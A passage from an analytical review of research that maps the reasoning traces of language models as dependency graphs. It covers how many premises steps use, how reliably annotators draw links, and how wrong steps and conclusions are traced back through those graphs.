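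This figure is hard to interpret because a tree allows each step only one parent, so turning a graph into a tree removes extra premises as well as crossings. With an average in-degree of 1.74, dropping the extra premises alone would remove 42.6% of the arrows. Lee and colleagues don't say whether their figure includes them. If it counts only crossings, interleaving is very common, but if it also counts extra premises, much of it could come from steps with two premises. Crossing arrows can also be short, as both of those in the pens trace span just two steps. The long restatements and returns to earlier answers are therefore better evidence that dependence isn't always local.

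Readers can also have trouble following these links. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) asked nine experienced users of reasoning models to find the errors in an example trace and explain their causes. Four said they couldn't trace premises to conclusions, which Chen and colleagues attribute to self-corrections, branching and changes to earlier claims. Nine people and one example are a small basis for a general claim, but the difficulty suggests that some steps depended on lines other than the one just before them.

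### How alike the reasoning models are

Lee and colleagues also compared the models by the kinds of connection in their traces. They classified each arrow by its type and the types of the two steps it connects, for example a verify arrow from a reasoning step to a planning step, and calculated how often each combination occurs. They then measured the difference between two models with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and at most 1.

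Averaged over the three datasets, the divergence was 0.083 between Qwen2.5-32B and DeepSeek-V3, but only 0.010 between their reasoning counterparts, QwQ and DeepSeek-R1. The traces varied more by task than by model. Debate traces often go from plan to plan as the model lists its arguments, AIME traces contain more derivations that build on earlier ones, and GPQA traces more often reach a second answer that agrees with the first.

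Lee and colleagues take this similarity as a sign that other reasoning models would look much the same. The comparison shows that QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 mix plans, checks and derivations in similar proportions, but this is only indirect evidence about in-degree, since a model with twice as many arrows of every kind would have a divergence of 0 from the original. The range of 1.3 to 2.0 is a better reason to expect a small in-degree in other models.

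### Other graphs of reasoning traces

Several other studies draw graphs of reasoning traces, but by different rules, so their numbers would not be directly comparable. In *Mapping the Minds of LLMs*, Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2025) merge the paragraphs of a trace into larger steps. A model then repeatedly labels every pair of steps as supporting, contradicting or independent, and Xiong and colleagues keep the links it labels consistently enough.

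One of their measures is the *convergence ratio*, the share of steps with an in-degree above 1. This would be a useful companion to an average, because an average of 1.5 could mean that half the steps have two premises and the rest one, or that a handful have dozens. Another is *exploration density*, the number of arrows $|E|$ divided by the number of ordered pairs of steps:

$$\rho_E = \frac{|E|}{|V|(|V|-1)}.$$

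A graph with $|V|$ steps and average in-degree $d$ has a density of $d/(|V|-1)$. If the in-degree stays at 1.5, the density falls from 0.05 in a trace of 30 steps to 0.003 in one of 450, even though each step uses as many premises on average as before. Xiong and colleagues report that both measures correlate strongly with the accuracy of the answers. For density, part of that correlation may come from trace length.

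Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, studied three small reasoning models and divided the GPQA traces of one, a 7-billion-parameter model, into about 62 steps each. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct judged each pair of steps separately, up to 1,891 pairs for a 62-step trace, choosing among several relations. One of these, *observation*, covers steps connected only indirectly. Banfi and colleagues don't report an average in-degree, but their graphs probably have more arrows per step than those of Lee and colleagues, because pairwise judging tends to include indirect premises, as Mukherjee and colleagues found in short chains.

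Banfi and colleagues do show that some steps have a high in-degree and that these steps matter. They trained a neural network to predict from the graph, without the text, whether a trace ends in the right answer. They then used a second method to find which steps the network's predictions relied on. For correct traces, these were mostly in the first quarter, where the model sets out the problem and plans its approach. For wrong traces, they were more often in the middle, at steps that bring together several lines of reasoning, which the paper calls *synthesis sinks*. The paper notes that this pattern doesn't show that such steps cause the errors. The average in-degree can be low even if each trace contains a few synthesis sinks, and someone looking for mistakes might start with them.

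Other schemes treat abandoned attempts differently. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (2025) has a model draw an arrow only where a later step uses information from an earlier one. The arrow to a new attempt must start at the point where that attempt branched off, not at the abandoned attempt before it. The pens trace would lose its attack arrow from s2 to s4 under this rule, because s4 goes back to the question.

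Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, define a step's sources almost as Mukherjee and colleagues define a premise set, but they assume that the question is always available, so it never adds to the count. They also connect the whole set to the step with a single joint arrow, which shows that s3 needs s1 and s2 together. Separate arrows don't show this. Because every step has exactly one incoming joint arrow, the number of steps in the set should be compared with an in-degree, not the number of arrows.

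### Why trees can't settle the question

Some of the better-known formats for long traces are trees, including LCoT2Tree (Jiang et al., 2025) and ReJump (Zeng et al., 2025). Both arrange the paragraphs of a trace so that a new branch starts wherever the model backtracks or checks its work. This makes it easy to see how many approaches the model tried and where it abandoned them.

But in a tree every node except the root has exactly one parent. A tree with $n$ nodes has $n-1$ arrows, so its average in-degree is just under 1 whatever the model wrote. These formats therefore can't test whether steps use few premises. Step s3 of the pens trace has two premises, and a tree has to leave one out.

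Banfi and colleagues offer some evidence that the missing arrows carry information. On the 7-billion-parameter model's GPQA traces, their network correctly predicted whether the answer was right 70.5% of the time using the full graphs, compared with 68.2% using LCoT2Tree's trees. The gains for the two other models were 2.5 and 1.8 percentage points. These gains are small, about as large as the variation between repeated runs on different splits of the data. The two methods also construct their steps and links differently, so the additional parents may not explain all of the gain.

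### Models without a count

The three reasoning models that Lee and colleagues measured all have open weights, and the newest, GPT-oss-120B, dates from 2025. They did not measure distilled models, which learn to reason by imitating another model's traces. Two of the three models that Banfi and colleagues studied are distilled, but they did not report an average in-degree, so their graphs don't show whether the number stays small in such models.

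Closed models are a more serious omission, because they include the most capable systems. Lee and colleagues name o1, Gemini and Claude as models that might behave differently. Outside researchers would have difficulty testing this because, as Chen and colleagues point out, products such as ChatGPT often summarise the reasoning or hide parts of it. A graph of a summary would show how the summary's steps depend on one another, and the summary is likely to leave out the detours and corrections that make long traces a harder test than short ones.

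The studies also cover a narrow range of tasks. Lee and colleagues gave each model a single self-contained question, and neither they nor Banfi and colleagues included programming. A model that repairs a large program may have to combine an error message, several files and the results of earlier tests in one step, which could raise the in-degree.

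## How much of the small number comes from the way it is counted?

The average in-degree of 1.3 to 2.0 depends on more than the traces themselves. It also depends on what counts as a step, which sources an annotator records, and how many of them the annotator gets right. Even the eight-step pens trace gives quite different averages depending on how one treats the question:

| Treatment of the question | Arrows | Steps | Average |
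|---|---|---|---|
| Its arrows count | 14 | 8 | 1.75 |
| Its arrows count, and so does the question as a step | 14 | 9 | 1.56 |
| Its arrows don't count | 8 | 8 | 1.00 |
| Each fact in it counts as a separate source | 17 | 8 | 2.13 |

The last row resembles the method of *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026), which gives the annotating model the problem's facts as a numbered list. Step s1 then has two sources, the number of boxes and the number of pens in each.

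Lee and colleagues don't report their average without the question's arrows. Leaving them out would lower the average. For example, it would fall by 0.25 if one step in four uses the question. The drop would probably be larger for the science questions in GPQA, where traces often refer back to details such as reaction conditions. Since the question isn't an earlier step, the average number of earlier steps a step uses must be somewhat lower than 1.3 to 2.0 on these graphs.

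### Leaving out redundant sources

Because a step's sources should form a minimal set, an annotator records only one of two earlier steps if either would be enough. This lowers the count whenever a model derives the same result twice, which reasoning models often do. If each of the roughly 25 checks in an average trace produced a second source for some result, and three later steps used that result, recording both sources would add about 75 arrows, or 0.4 per step in a trace of 200 steps.

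The annotating model may not have applied the rule strictly. The general instructions in its prompt were to cover "all crucial antecedents" and didn't mention minimality. The looser rule in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* doesn't require minimality, so an annotator could reasonably add an arrow from the check in s7 to the answer in s8.

Similarly, when a model repeats a fact, a step that uses the fact gets an arrow only from the original statement. Suppose the pens trace had an extra line before s5, "As before, there are 60 pens." That line would get one arrow, from s1, and s5 would still take its 60 from s1. The trace would then have 15 arrows and 9 steps, an average of 1.67 arrows per step. Linking s5 to both copies would raise the average to 1.78. The rule therefore lowers the average slightly, and so does the repeated line, because it adds a step with only one source.

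Ignoring copies makes sense if the aim is to find out how much information a step needs, since a second copy of the 60 adds nothing. Ignoring a second derivation is more debatable. A result that two separate calculations support is safer than a result with one calculation behind it, and a minimal set doesn't show the difference. (Lee and colleagues' support arrows do record that two derivations agree, but they don't add to the in-degree of the steps that use the result.)

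### The size of a step

Suppose an annotator splits a step in two. The halves divide the original premises between them, and the second half gains an arrow from the first. The graph now has one more step and one more arrow, which pulls any average above 1 towards 1. If the annotator splits every step into $m$ parts in this way, an average in-degree of $d$ becomes

$$d' = 1 + \frac{d-1}{m}.$$

If steps depend on an average of 2 earlier steps, splitting each step in half lowers the average to 1.5, and splitting each into quarters lowers it to 1.25. Conversely, an average of 1.3 to 2.0 for half-steps corresponds to 1.6 to 3.0 for whole steps. These conversions are rough, because both halves of a step may depend on the same premise.

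The range in Lee and colleagues seems to match the 1.5 or so in PERL, but the match is less informative than it looks because the steps differ in size. Lee and colleagues, who describe their range as consistent with the finding of Mukherjee and colleagues that steps in short chains have few premises, use sentences or clauses as steps. Mukherjee and colleagues told o1-preview not to split a step even if it contained several calculations, and Lee and colleagues classify those steps as paragraphs. If Lee and colleagues had used paragraph-sized steps too, their range could have been well above the PERL figure.

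The model that divided the long traces also split them more finely than people did. Nearly all of its disagreements with the human annotators were over whether to split a sentence, and in 64.2% of cases the model was the one that split it. In the one example Lee and colleagues show, the two graphs match except for an extra arrow between the halves, as the formula assumes. They don't report how often such disagreements occur, but the effect is probably small. Even if they occurred in one sentence out of ten, the model would produce only about 3% more steps than people, and an average of 1.6 would fall by less than 0.02.

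### Premises and other arrows

PERL records only premises, so its average isn't directly comparable to one that also covers plans, comments and checks. Recalled facts show why it is hard to tell which way this affects the comparison. For example, suppose a sentence states the quadratic formula and then applies it to numbers from the question. In PERL this is one step with one premise, because Step 0 includes both the question and general mathematical principles. Lee and colleagues would split the sentence into two steps. The step that states the formula would have no sources, since the model recalled it from training, and the step that applies it would have two, the formula and the question. Two sources across two steps give an average of 1, the same as in PERL, although the step that applies the formula now has twice as many sources.

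A fairer comparison would include only the steps that derive something, and only their *infer* arrows. Lee and colleagues don't report this figure, but others could calculate it from their released dataset.

They also don't report the distribution of in-degrees, and neither do Mukherjee and colleagues, so a few steps could have many sources even though both averages are low. For example, a 200-step trace would average 1.6 sources per step if 194 steps had one source each and the other six had 21 each, and those six might contain most of the argument.

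### How accurate are the arrows?

All of this assumes that the annotator applied the rules correctly. Lee and colleagues tested how well their human annotators agreed on them. For every pair of steps in the hand-annotated traces, an annotator chose one of 15 options: no arrow, or an arrow with one of the 14 labels. They measured agreement over 122,630 pairs with Krippendorff's alpha,

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e},$$

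where $D_o$ is the disagreement observed and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. The correction for chance matters here because most pairs have no arrow, so even two people drawing arrows at random would agree on most pairs.

Alpha was 0.919, and researchers usually consider anything above 0.8 reliable. But the annotators were among the paper's authors, and they worked from the same division into steps, which one of them had made in advance. The figure shows that people who know the scheme well can apply it consistently, but not how well outsiders would agree.

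A model drew the arrows in the other 1,260 traces, and it agreed with people considerably less than people agreed with each other. Lee and colleagues report an alpha of 0.677 between the model and the human labels, compared with 0.919 between the human annotators. On the hand-annotated traces, the best model's F1 score for arrows, which is high only if both precision and recall are high, was 0.646.

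With an F1 of 0.646, the in-degree can still be off by less than a third. An arrow between the right steps with the wrong label, such as *execute* instead of *infer*, lowers F1 but doesn't change the in-degree. Missed arrows and false ones also cancel out in the count, as GPT-4o-mini's did in short chains.

Lee and colleagues don't report precision and recall separately, so we can't tell whether the model's average is too high or too low. Suppose it is 1.6. If precision is 80% and recall is 54%, which gives about the reported F1, the true average is 2.4. If those two values are swapped, it is 1.1, so the average is small in both cases.

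Lee and colleagues found some direct evidence of missed arrows. They checked 30 pairs of steps that had no arrow but scored very high on a measure of causal dependence, and judged that seven of them (23.3%) should have had one. They chose these pairs because a link seemed especially likely, so the rate can't be applied to ordinary pairs.

### Why correcting the model gives a higher score

Lee and colleagues also report an F1 of 0.869 for arrows. One person reviewed 30 of the automatically annotated traces, ten from each dataset, and corrected the model's labels and arrows. The score measures how closely the model's original version matches the corrected one.

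The difference between 0.646 and 0.869 comes at least partly from what the annotators started with. An annotator who starts with a blank page has to find every arrow, while someone correcting a finished graph can leave an arrow in place unless it looks wrong, and may not notice a missing one. *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations* (Berzak, Huang and colleagues, 2016) studied this problem in grammatical analysis, where people often create reference data by editing a program's output. The editors' judgments shifted towards the program's answers, which made the program seem more accurate than it was and lowered the quality of the data.

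Some of the difference may be legitimate, because a step can have more than one minimal set, as s8 does in the pens trace. Two people working independently may choose different sets, but a person correcting the model can accept whichever valid set the model gave. The two tests also used different traces, and the person making corrections had to keep the model's division into steps.

Lee and colleagues call the higher figure a measure of acceptability and expect annotation from scratch to give a lower one. The higher figure means that a reader finds most of the arrows reasonable, while 0.646 is the better estimate of how closely the model reproduces a graph that a human made independently. The same caution applies to the hand check of PERL if the checkers were looking at o1-preview's answers as they worked.

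### Which model drew the arrows?

Lee and colleagues name their annotating models inconsistently. In the main text, Gemini 3.1 Flash classifies steps, scoring 0.865, and Gemini 3 Pro draws arrows, scoring 0.646. The table of scores lists the same results under Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the appendix uses both names for the Pro model. The names in the table seem most likely to be correct, since they appear beside the scores. If Gemini 3 Pro actually drew the arrows, the 0.646 is a different model's score.

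For 289 of the 1,260 traces, or 23%, the Pro model's service failed three times in a row. Lee and colleagues write that they then used Gemini 3 Flash for all of the annotation, including the arrows, for which its F1 was 0.583. These traces were probably among the longest, because annotating them took 754 million input tokens, or 2.6 million per trace, compared with less than half a million per trace for the other 971. The weaker model may therefore have drawn many of the graphs that matter most for testing whether in-degree grows with length.

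Even that is uncertain. The reported cost of this second run, $1,571.59, fits the Pro model's prices. At Flash prices, the run would have cost about $390. But the reported costs may be based on Pro prices for all tokens, since the cost of the first run, which used both models, also fits those prices.

### Could the method explain the result?

The counting rules clearly affect the average, but they don't guarantee that it stays low as traces grow. A step that picks the largest of thirty calculated values depends on all thirty, even if the annotator lists only the minimal set. If a model regularly stopped to combine everything it had found so far, its average in-degree would rise with the length of the trace. Lee and colleagues applied the same rules to every model and task, and the average stayed low even though graph sizes varied more than fifteenfold.

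Even under fairly pessimistic assumptions, the errors together don't make the number large. The top of the range is 2.0. If the annotating model had the low recall in the example above, the true average would be about 3. If its steps were also half the size they should be, the average for whole steps would be about 4.9. One of QwQ's AIME traces would then have about 228 steps, and a step would on average use about five of the 113 earlier steps available to it.

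The evidence that the number grows only slowly with length is weaker. The 31 hand-annotated traces average about 68 steps, while QwQ's AIME traces average 456, so the F1 of 0.646 may not hold for the longest traces. A model searching a longer trace may miss more of the distant sources, and it was instructed to expect most sources nearby. If the true in-degree doubled between the shortest and longest traces while recall fell by half, the measured count would stay flat.

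If the number of earlier steps each step depends on grew in proportion to the trace's length, however, the annotating model would have to miss about nine out of ten arrows in the longest traces to hide that growth. The person who corrected the 30 graphs, ten of them for AIME problems, would probably have noticed that many missing arrows, even when starting from the model's version.

### What a better count would report

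Without any new annotation, researchers could use the released graphs to report the full distribution of in-degrees for each type of step, with and without the question, and separate *infer* arrows from the rest. They could also merge sentences into paragraphs and count again, which would allow a fairer comparison with PERL and show how much the average depends on the size of a step. Lee and colleagues had GPT-5.1 re-annotate DeepSeek-R1's AIME traces to test some of their other findings. Comparing the average in-degree in the two sets of graphs would show how much the average depends on the annotating model.

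To measure accuracy on long traces, people would have to annotate some traces of several hundred steps from scratch, then compare the model's precision and recall on nearby sources with its precision and recall on distant ones. Where a step has more than one sufficient set, they could record all of them to distinguish results with two independent derivations from results with one.

A better count could also record how strong each link is. Banfi and colleagues give every arrow a strength score as well as a type. The annotating model in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* lists only direct dependencies and rates its confidence in each from 0 to 1, leaving out anything below 0.3. The sample output in its prompt has three steps and three links, with confidences of 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. The average is therefore one link per step at the 0.3 cut-off, but would fall to two-thirds at a cut-off of 0.85.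 Reporting the average at several cut-offs would show whether a low in-degree depends on discarding many weak links, although the model's stated confidence would need checking against human judgment.

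## How is a conclusion traced back to the steps that support it?

To trace a conclusion, we start there and follow the arrows backwards. We collect the steps the conclusion uses, then the steps those use, and so on until the arrows lead to no new steps. The collected steps are the conclusion's supporting steps.

A program can trace a conclusion back to its supporting steps in a single backward pass. It marks the conclusion, then goes back through the trace one step at a time. Whenever it reaches a marked step, it marks that step's sources too. One pass is enough because every arrow points from an earlier step to a later one, so the program reaches each step only after checking every later step that could use it.

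The work of tracing a conclusion is proportional to the number of steps plus the number of arrows. With $n$ steps and an average in-degree of $d$, that is about $n(1+d)$ operations. QwQ's AIME traces average 456 steps with at most about 2 arrows each, so tracing takes under 1,400 operations. If every step used every earlier one, there would be 104,000 arrows to follow, and a trace twice as long would have four times as many. A computer can easily handle either number, so the saving matters more to a person, who has one or two lines to look up at each step instead of a couple of hundred.

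Finding the arrows takes the most computation, since it requires one query to a model for each step. Someone tracing only one conclusion can avoid some of these queries by asking for a step's premises only when the trace reaches that step.

### Justification and history

In the pens trace, the only arrow into s8 ("the answer is 13") comes from s6, which divides 52 by 4. The 52 comes from s5, which uses the 60 from s1, and s1 uses only the question. The supporting steps are s1, s5 and s6, three of the seven earlier steps. s8 does not depend on the misreading in s2, its result in s3, the correction in s4 or the check in s7.

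But the model might never have written s5 without first correcting itself in s4. An annotator who wants to record this can add an arrow from s4 to s5. Tracing back from s8 then also leads to s4, and from there to s2, the step that s4 corrects. This gives s8 five supporting steps and excludes only s3 and s7.

The three-step answer gives the *justification* for the conclusion. Someone deciding whether to believe that each person gets 13 pens can check only those three lines. A developer studying why the model misreads questions would want the five-step answer, because it gives more of the *history* of how the model reached the conclusion.

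The arrow labels in Lee and colleagues help separate the two, because a tracer can choose which labels to follow. A tracer looking for justification could ignore the attack arrow from s2 to s4, but should not ignore all attack arrows, because they also appear in proofs by contradiction. One example in the annotation guide assumes that some integer $m$ satisfies $m^2 = 4n + 3$ and later concludes that no such integer exists. An attack arrow runs from the assumption to the conclusion, even though the assumption is part of the proof.

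Chen and colleagues built ReasonDiag, a tool that traces only justification. It links steps that make a checkable claim and leaves out plans and comments. Their example asks how many years passed between the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope and 2025. The model's reasoning gives the launch year as 1992 instead of 1990, then subtracts. The subtraction is valid given that date, so a reader who looks only at the last line finds no error, but can find the false date by following the link back one step.

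Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Giving Credit Where It's Due*, replace the yes-or-no answer with a score. The final answer starts with a score of 1, and each step divides its own score among its sources:

$$r_i = \sum_{j} \frac{\gamma_{ij}}{W_j}\, r_j .$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of step $i$, the sum runs over the steps $j$ that use it, $\gamma_{ij}$ is the weight of the arrow from $i$ to $j$, and $W_j$ is the total weight of the arrows into $j$. An arrow has the most weight when the later step strictly needs the earlier one, less when the earlier step is helpful context, and none when the later step only repeats the earlier one. A step with no path to the answer scores 0.

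In the pens trace, with the question left out, s1, s5 and s6 all score 1. If we add the arrow from s4 to s5 and count it as context, with half the weight of the arrow from s1, then s5 passes two-thirds of its score to s1 and one-third to s4. If the arrow from s2 to s4 has any weight, s4 passes that whole third to s2, its only source.

The misreading thus gets a third of a point. Zhou and colleagues point out that a wrong step can support everything after it, so they combine this score with a second one, which measures how each step changes the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. They used the two scores to train models to reason more briefly. On four maths benchmarks, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote 8% to 31% fewer reasoning tokens than with the standard training method, and its accuracy rose.

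### Few premises, many supporting steps

A step with a low in-degree can still have many supporting steps. In a plain chain, each step's only premise is the one before it, but the last step depends on all the others. The short chains in PERL are close to plain chains, since most of each one lies on a single path.

With two premises per step, the list of supporting steps can grow even faster. The conclusion has two sources, those two have up to four between them, and eight levels back the total could reach 510, which is more steps than an average QwQ trace on AIME contains. A conclusion can also have a high in-degree but few supporting steps. If the last line of a 100-step trace combines ten facts that the model recalled from training, it has an in-degree of 10, but the other 89 steps don't support it.

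Tracing a conclusion back to its supporting steps shortens the chain of thought only if some steps don't support the conclusion. *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* describes three patterns in dependency graphs: progression, branching and merging. Tracing keeps every step in a progression, and it keeps any branch that later merges into the argument for the answer. It omits branches that never merge, such as an abandoned approach or a check that no later step uses.

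How much drops out depends heavily on the task. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ARBOR*, represent a trace as a tree whose nodes are intermediate results, and trace an answer along the path from the root to the node where the model commits to it. They gave Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, three kinds of puzzle:

- In PlanBench, the model plans a sequence of actions, each of which has to be possible in the situation left by the previous ones. The tree is a chain that rarely branches, so nearly every action in it would support the final plan.
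- In the 24 Game, the model combines given numbers to make 24. The tree is a shallow fan of attempts from the same starting point. If the twelfth attempt succeeds and all are about equally long, the path to the answer contains about a twelfth of the attempted steps.
- In ZebraLogic, the model works out from clues who lives in which house. The tree is one long chain that splits at a few assumptions.

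All three are trees, so the average in-degree is just under 1 in each, but the share of steps that support the conclusion could range from nearly all to a small fraction.

Detours can also be long. When Qwen3-8B set aside an assumption that could still have led to a solution and later returned to it, the text in between made up a median of 20.8% of the trace. Some of that text may have led to the answer, so it was not necessarily all wasted.

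A branch that the model rules out can still be part of the justification for its answer. In one ZebraLogic trace, the model considered two cases from step 66, ruled out Case 1 at step 112 and then turned to Case 2. The path to an answer under Case 2 doesn't include the steps that ruled out Case 1. A reader can check that the answer fits the clues without those steps, but needs them to see why no other answer is possible.

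The most useful figure would be the share of steps that support the final answer. Lee and colleagues don't report this share, and they leave tracing all the premises of a conclusion to future work. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* defines a similar measure, *flow coherence*, as the share of steps that lie on a path from the question to the answer. Flow coherence would miss some supporting steps, because a fact that the model recalls from training may have no arrow leading to it from the question.

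### What happens to wrong steps

There is better evidence about wrong steps. Lee and colleagues had a model judge whether each reasoning step in the AIME and GPQA traces was correct, then used the graphs to see whether the wrong ones led to the final answer. In their reasoning models, 79.6% of wrong steps didn't connect to it, 6.0% fed a correct answer and 14.4% fed a wrong one. The results for each model, in per cent except for the counts, were:

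| Task and model | Wrong steps | Unused | Fed a correct answer | Fed a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, QwQ-32B | 123 | 79.7 | 9.8 | 10.6 |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1 | 215 | 89.3 | 3.7 | 7.0 |
| AIME, GPT-oss-120B | 61 | 63.9 | 3.3 | 32.8 |
| AIME, Qwen2.5-32B | 83 | 33.7 | 3.6 | 62.7 |
| AIME, DeepSeek-V3 | 200 | 90.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| GPQA, QwQ-32B | 3,398 | 82.8 | 6.0 | 11.2 |
| GPQA, DeepSeek-R1 | 2,928 | 86.4 | 5.3 | 8.3 |
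| GPQA, GPT-oss-120B | 1,409 | 75.2 | 7.7 | 17.1 |
| GPQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 438 | 39.0 | 23.3 | 37.7 |
| GPQA, DeepSeek-V3 | 405 | 28.9 | 11.6 | 59.5 |

The headline figures are unweighted averages over the six rows for reasoning models, so GPT-oss-120B's 61 wrong steps on AIME count as much as QwQ's 3,398 on GPQA. When all 8,134 wrong steps are pooled, 82.8% are unused, 6.0% contribute to a correct answer and 11.2% contribute to a wrong one.

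The paper states that 32.8% of the wrong steps that reached a final answer reached a correct one, but dividing 6.0 by 20.4 gives 29.4%. The figures differ because 32.8% is the average of six separate ratios, one for each row. The pooled figure is 34.9%.

On GPQA, the reasoning models left at least 75% of their wrong steps unused, compared with 39% or less for the two non-reasoning models. The AIME results are less clear. According to the paper's appendix, the non-reasoning models left a small share of their wrong steps unused there, but DeepSeek-V3 has the highest share in the table. AIME has only 30 problems, so a few long failed attempts could account for most of DeepSeek-V3's 200 wrong steps.

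A wrong step would also look unused if the annotating model had missed an arrow. Lee and colleagues checked 30 unused wrong steps by hand. The reasoning model had abandoned the approach in 12 cases, corrected the mistake in 10 and rejected the underlying assumption in 3. Two were irrelevant facts, and in the other 3 the annotating model had missed an arrow. If one in ten of the unused steps actually led to the answer, the 79.6% figure would fall to about 72%. With a sample of 30, the true share of unused wrong steps with a missed arrow could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 27%.

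The share of wrong steps that go unused was also nearly the same when GPT-5.1 re-annotated DeepSeek-R1's AIME traces, at 89.7% compared with 89.3% in the original graphs. However, the split among the remaining wrong steps changed. In the original graphs, 7.0% of wrong steps fed into a wrong answer and 3.7% into a correct one, while in GPT-5.1's graphs the figures were 1.1% and 9.2%. The remaining steps are few, about 23 in the original graphs, so the claim that most wrong steps go unused is firmer than any claim about the rest.

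We can't read 79.6% as the share of *all* steps that go unused. Models often abandon an approach because something in it went wrong, so wrong steps are probably more common in abandoned branches than elsewhere.

Lee and colleagues looked at places where the model explicitly corrected an earlier statement within a few steps. In one, it first put the mass of a chemical group at 31 and then recalculated it as 45. The judging model rated 64% of the original statements and 84% of the corrections correct. About 5% of the original statements and 20% of the corrections went on to support a correct final answer. Although most corrections were rated correct, 80% didn't support a correct answer, because they went unused or the final answer was wrong.

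(The 5% also suggests that the tracing didn't follow attack arrows. Each original has an attack arrow to its correction, so following those arrows would have connected the originals to the answer at least as often as the corrections.)

Li and colleagues report less reassuring results from puzzles in which a model translates each step into a fixed format and a program then checks it against the rules. They found that Qwen3-8B seldom caught steps that its earlier results didn't support, and that these steps often became part of the answer. Traces in which the model derived something its earlier results ruled out had 2.9 times the odds of ending in a wrong answer, compared with other traces of the same length on the same task.

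The two findings don't necessarily conflict. Qwen3-8B is much smaller than the models in the table, and a wrong step in a task like PlanBench is unlikely to become irrelevant, because each later action builds on the situation it created. Most wrong steps may well be harmless in traces with many abandoned branches but not in traces that are nearly a single chain.

### Missing links and false ones

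Tracing is more sensitive to annotation errors than counting dependencies is. A missed arrow lowers the average in-degree only slightly, but it can disconnect the conclusion from all the steps that support it.

The larger models that Mukherjee and colleagues tested found roughly 90% of the listed premises. Suppose a model finds each link with probability 0.9 and its misses are independent. A path of $k$ links then survives intact with probability

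$$0.9^k .$$

If a model finds each link with probability 0.9, independently of the others, its chance of recovering a whole path of 6 links, about the depth of a PERL chain, is 0.53. For a path of 50 links, the chance is 0.005. Tracing back along a plain chain of 50 links would recover only about nine of the 50 earlier steps on average, because the first missing link ends the search. To recover the whole chain nine times out of ten, the model would have to find 99.8% of the links.

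Parallel paths make this much less severe. If a trace splits into two one-step lines and then merges them, and does this 25 times in a row, its last step is still 50 links from its first. But each round has two routes of two links, and each route stays intact with probability 0.81. At least one stays intact with probability $1 - 0.19^2 = 0.964$, so the first step stays connected to the last with probability $0.964^{25}$, or about 0.40. The average in-degree of this trace is only 1.33, near the bottom of the range that Lee and colleagues found, so even a few merging lines can make a large difference. Tracing would still lose some of the steps in between.

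Misses are probably not independent either. If a model mostly misses distant sources, each local stretch of reasoning will stay connected, and the missing links will be those that reach back past an abandoned attempt to an earlier result. Losing one of these can cut off the whole first part of a solution from the conclusion.

False links cause the opposite problem. An extra premise does little harm when someone checks a single step, but when someone traces a conclusion, it adds its own supporting steps too. If an annotator wrongly drew an arrow from s3 to s5, perhaps because both steps subtract something from 60, the justification of s8 would grow from three steps to five and include the misreading. In a long trace, one false arrow from the end of an abandoned 80-step attempt could add most of that attempt to the justification.

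However, the indirect premises that pairwise annotation tends to add, such as s1 for s6, are harmless here because tracing would have reached them anyway. They can even help when a direct link is missing. If the model misses the arrow from s5 to s6 but draws the one from s1 to s6, tracing loses s5 but still finds s1. Listing only direct dependencies keeps the in-degree low but removes these backup links.

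If each link has a confidence score, as in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, a tracer could combine the scores along a path. For example, if two consecutive links have scores of 0.9 and 0.8, and these are accurate, independent probabilities, the chance that both links are real is 0.72. The tracer could then show which supporting steps are doubtful instead of including or excluding each one outright.

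### Conclusions with two derivations

Suppose the pens trace had another line before s8: "Each person's share of the 60 is 15, less 2 for the pens given away, so 13." The answer would then have two derivations, either of which would be enough to support it. Tracing back through s6 gives s1, s5 and s6, while tracing back through the new line gives only s1 and the new line.

Ordinary arrows can't properly represent two alternative derivations. A minimal set leaves one of them out, but if an annotator draws arrows to s8 from both s6 and the new line, the graph looks as though the answer needs both. The joint arrows of Liu and colleagues could solve this if their scheme allowed a step to have a separate joint arrow for each derivation.

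With both derivations on record, a tracer could see that a mistake in s5 would undermine only the first, and the second would still support the answer. A mistake in s1 would undermine both, since each starts from the 60 pens. The steps that all derivations share are therefore the most important to check, and two derivations that look independent may share many steps.

In Lee and colleagues' graphs, support arrows connect conclusions that agree. Someone who traces back from the last conclusion but ignores these arrows may find only a brief final check and miss the main solution, which led to an earlier conclusion.

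Second derivations may also explain some of the wrong steps that led to a correct answer. Lee and colleagues interpret these steps as errors the model ignored, but if one derivation contains a mistake and another is sound, the model can be right to keep the answer. The two derivations could agree fairly easily on GPQA, because its questions are multiple-choice and a faulty calculation can still lead to the same option as a correct one.

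## Does checking a step against its premises alone find more errors?

Tracing a conclusion identifies the steps that need checking. If a step has only one or two premises, a checker could check it against those alone. This might make mistakes easier to notice, since irrelevant text can distract a language model. A short excerpt also takes less compute to process than a trace of several hundred steps.

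Ling and colleagues first had GPT-3.5-turbo check whole chains at once. Even with two worked examples in the prompt, it accepted 97% of the valid chains and rejected only 7% of the flawed ones. They suspected irrelevant statements were the cause, so they had the model check one step at a time and showed it only the lines the step cited.

That changes two things, and a checker could do the first without the second. *Verify to Amplify* (2026), a theoretical study of how to train models to check reasoning, assumes that a checker can judge each step separately, but it lets the checker see the problem and all the preceding steps. Ling and colleagues also tested this version. For each task they used 50 valid chains and 50 flawed ones, as judged by people, and a chain passed only if all its steps did. Each cell gives the percentage of valid chains accepted, then of flawed chains rejected:

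| Task | All earlier lines shown | Only cited lines shown |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 64, 56 | 84, 84 |
| AQuA (multiple-choice algebra) | 54, 68 | 72, 62 |
| MATH | 58, 56 | 70, 76 |
| AddSub (simple sums) | 95, 24 | 95, 40 |
| Date questions | 26, 76 | 90, 56 |
| Last Letters | 96, 5 | 96, 6 |
| Average | 66, 48 | 85, 54 |

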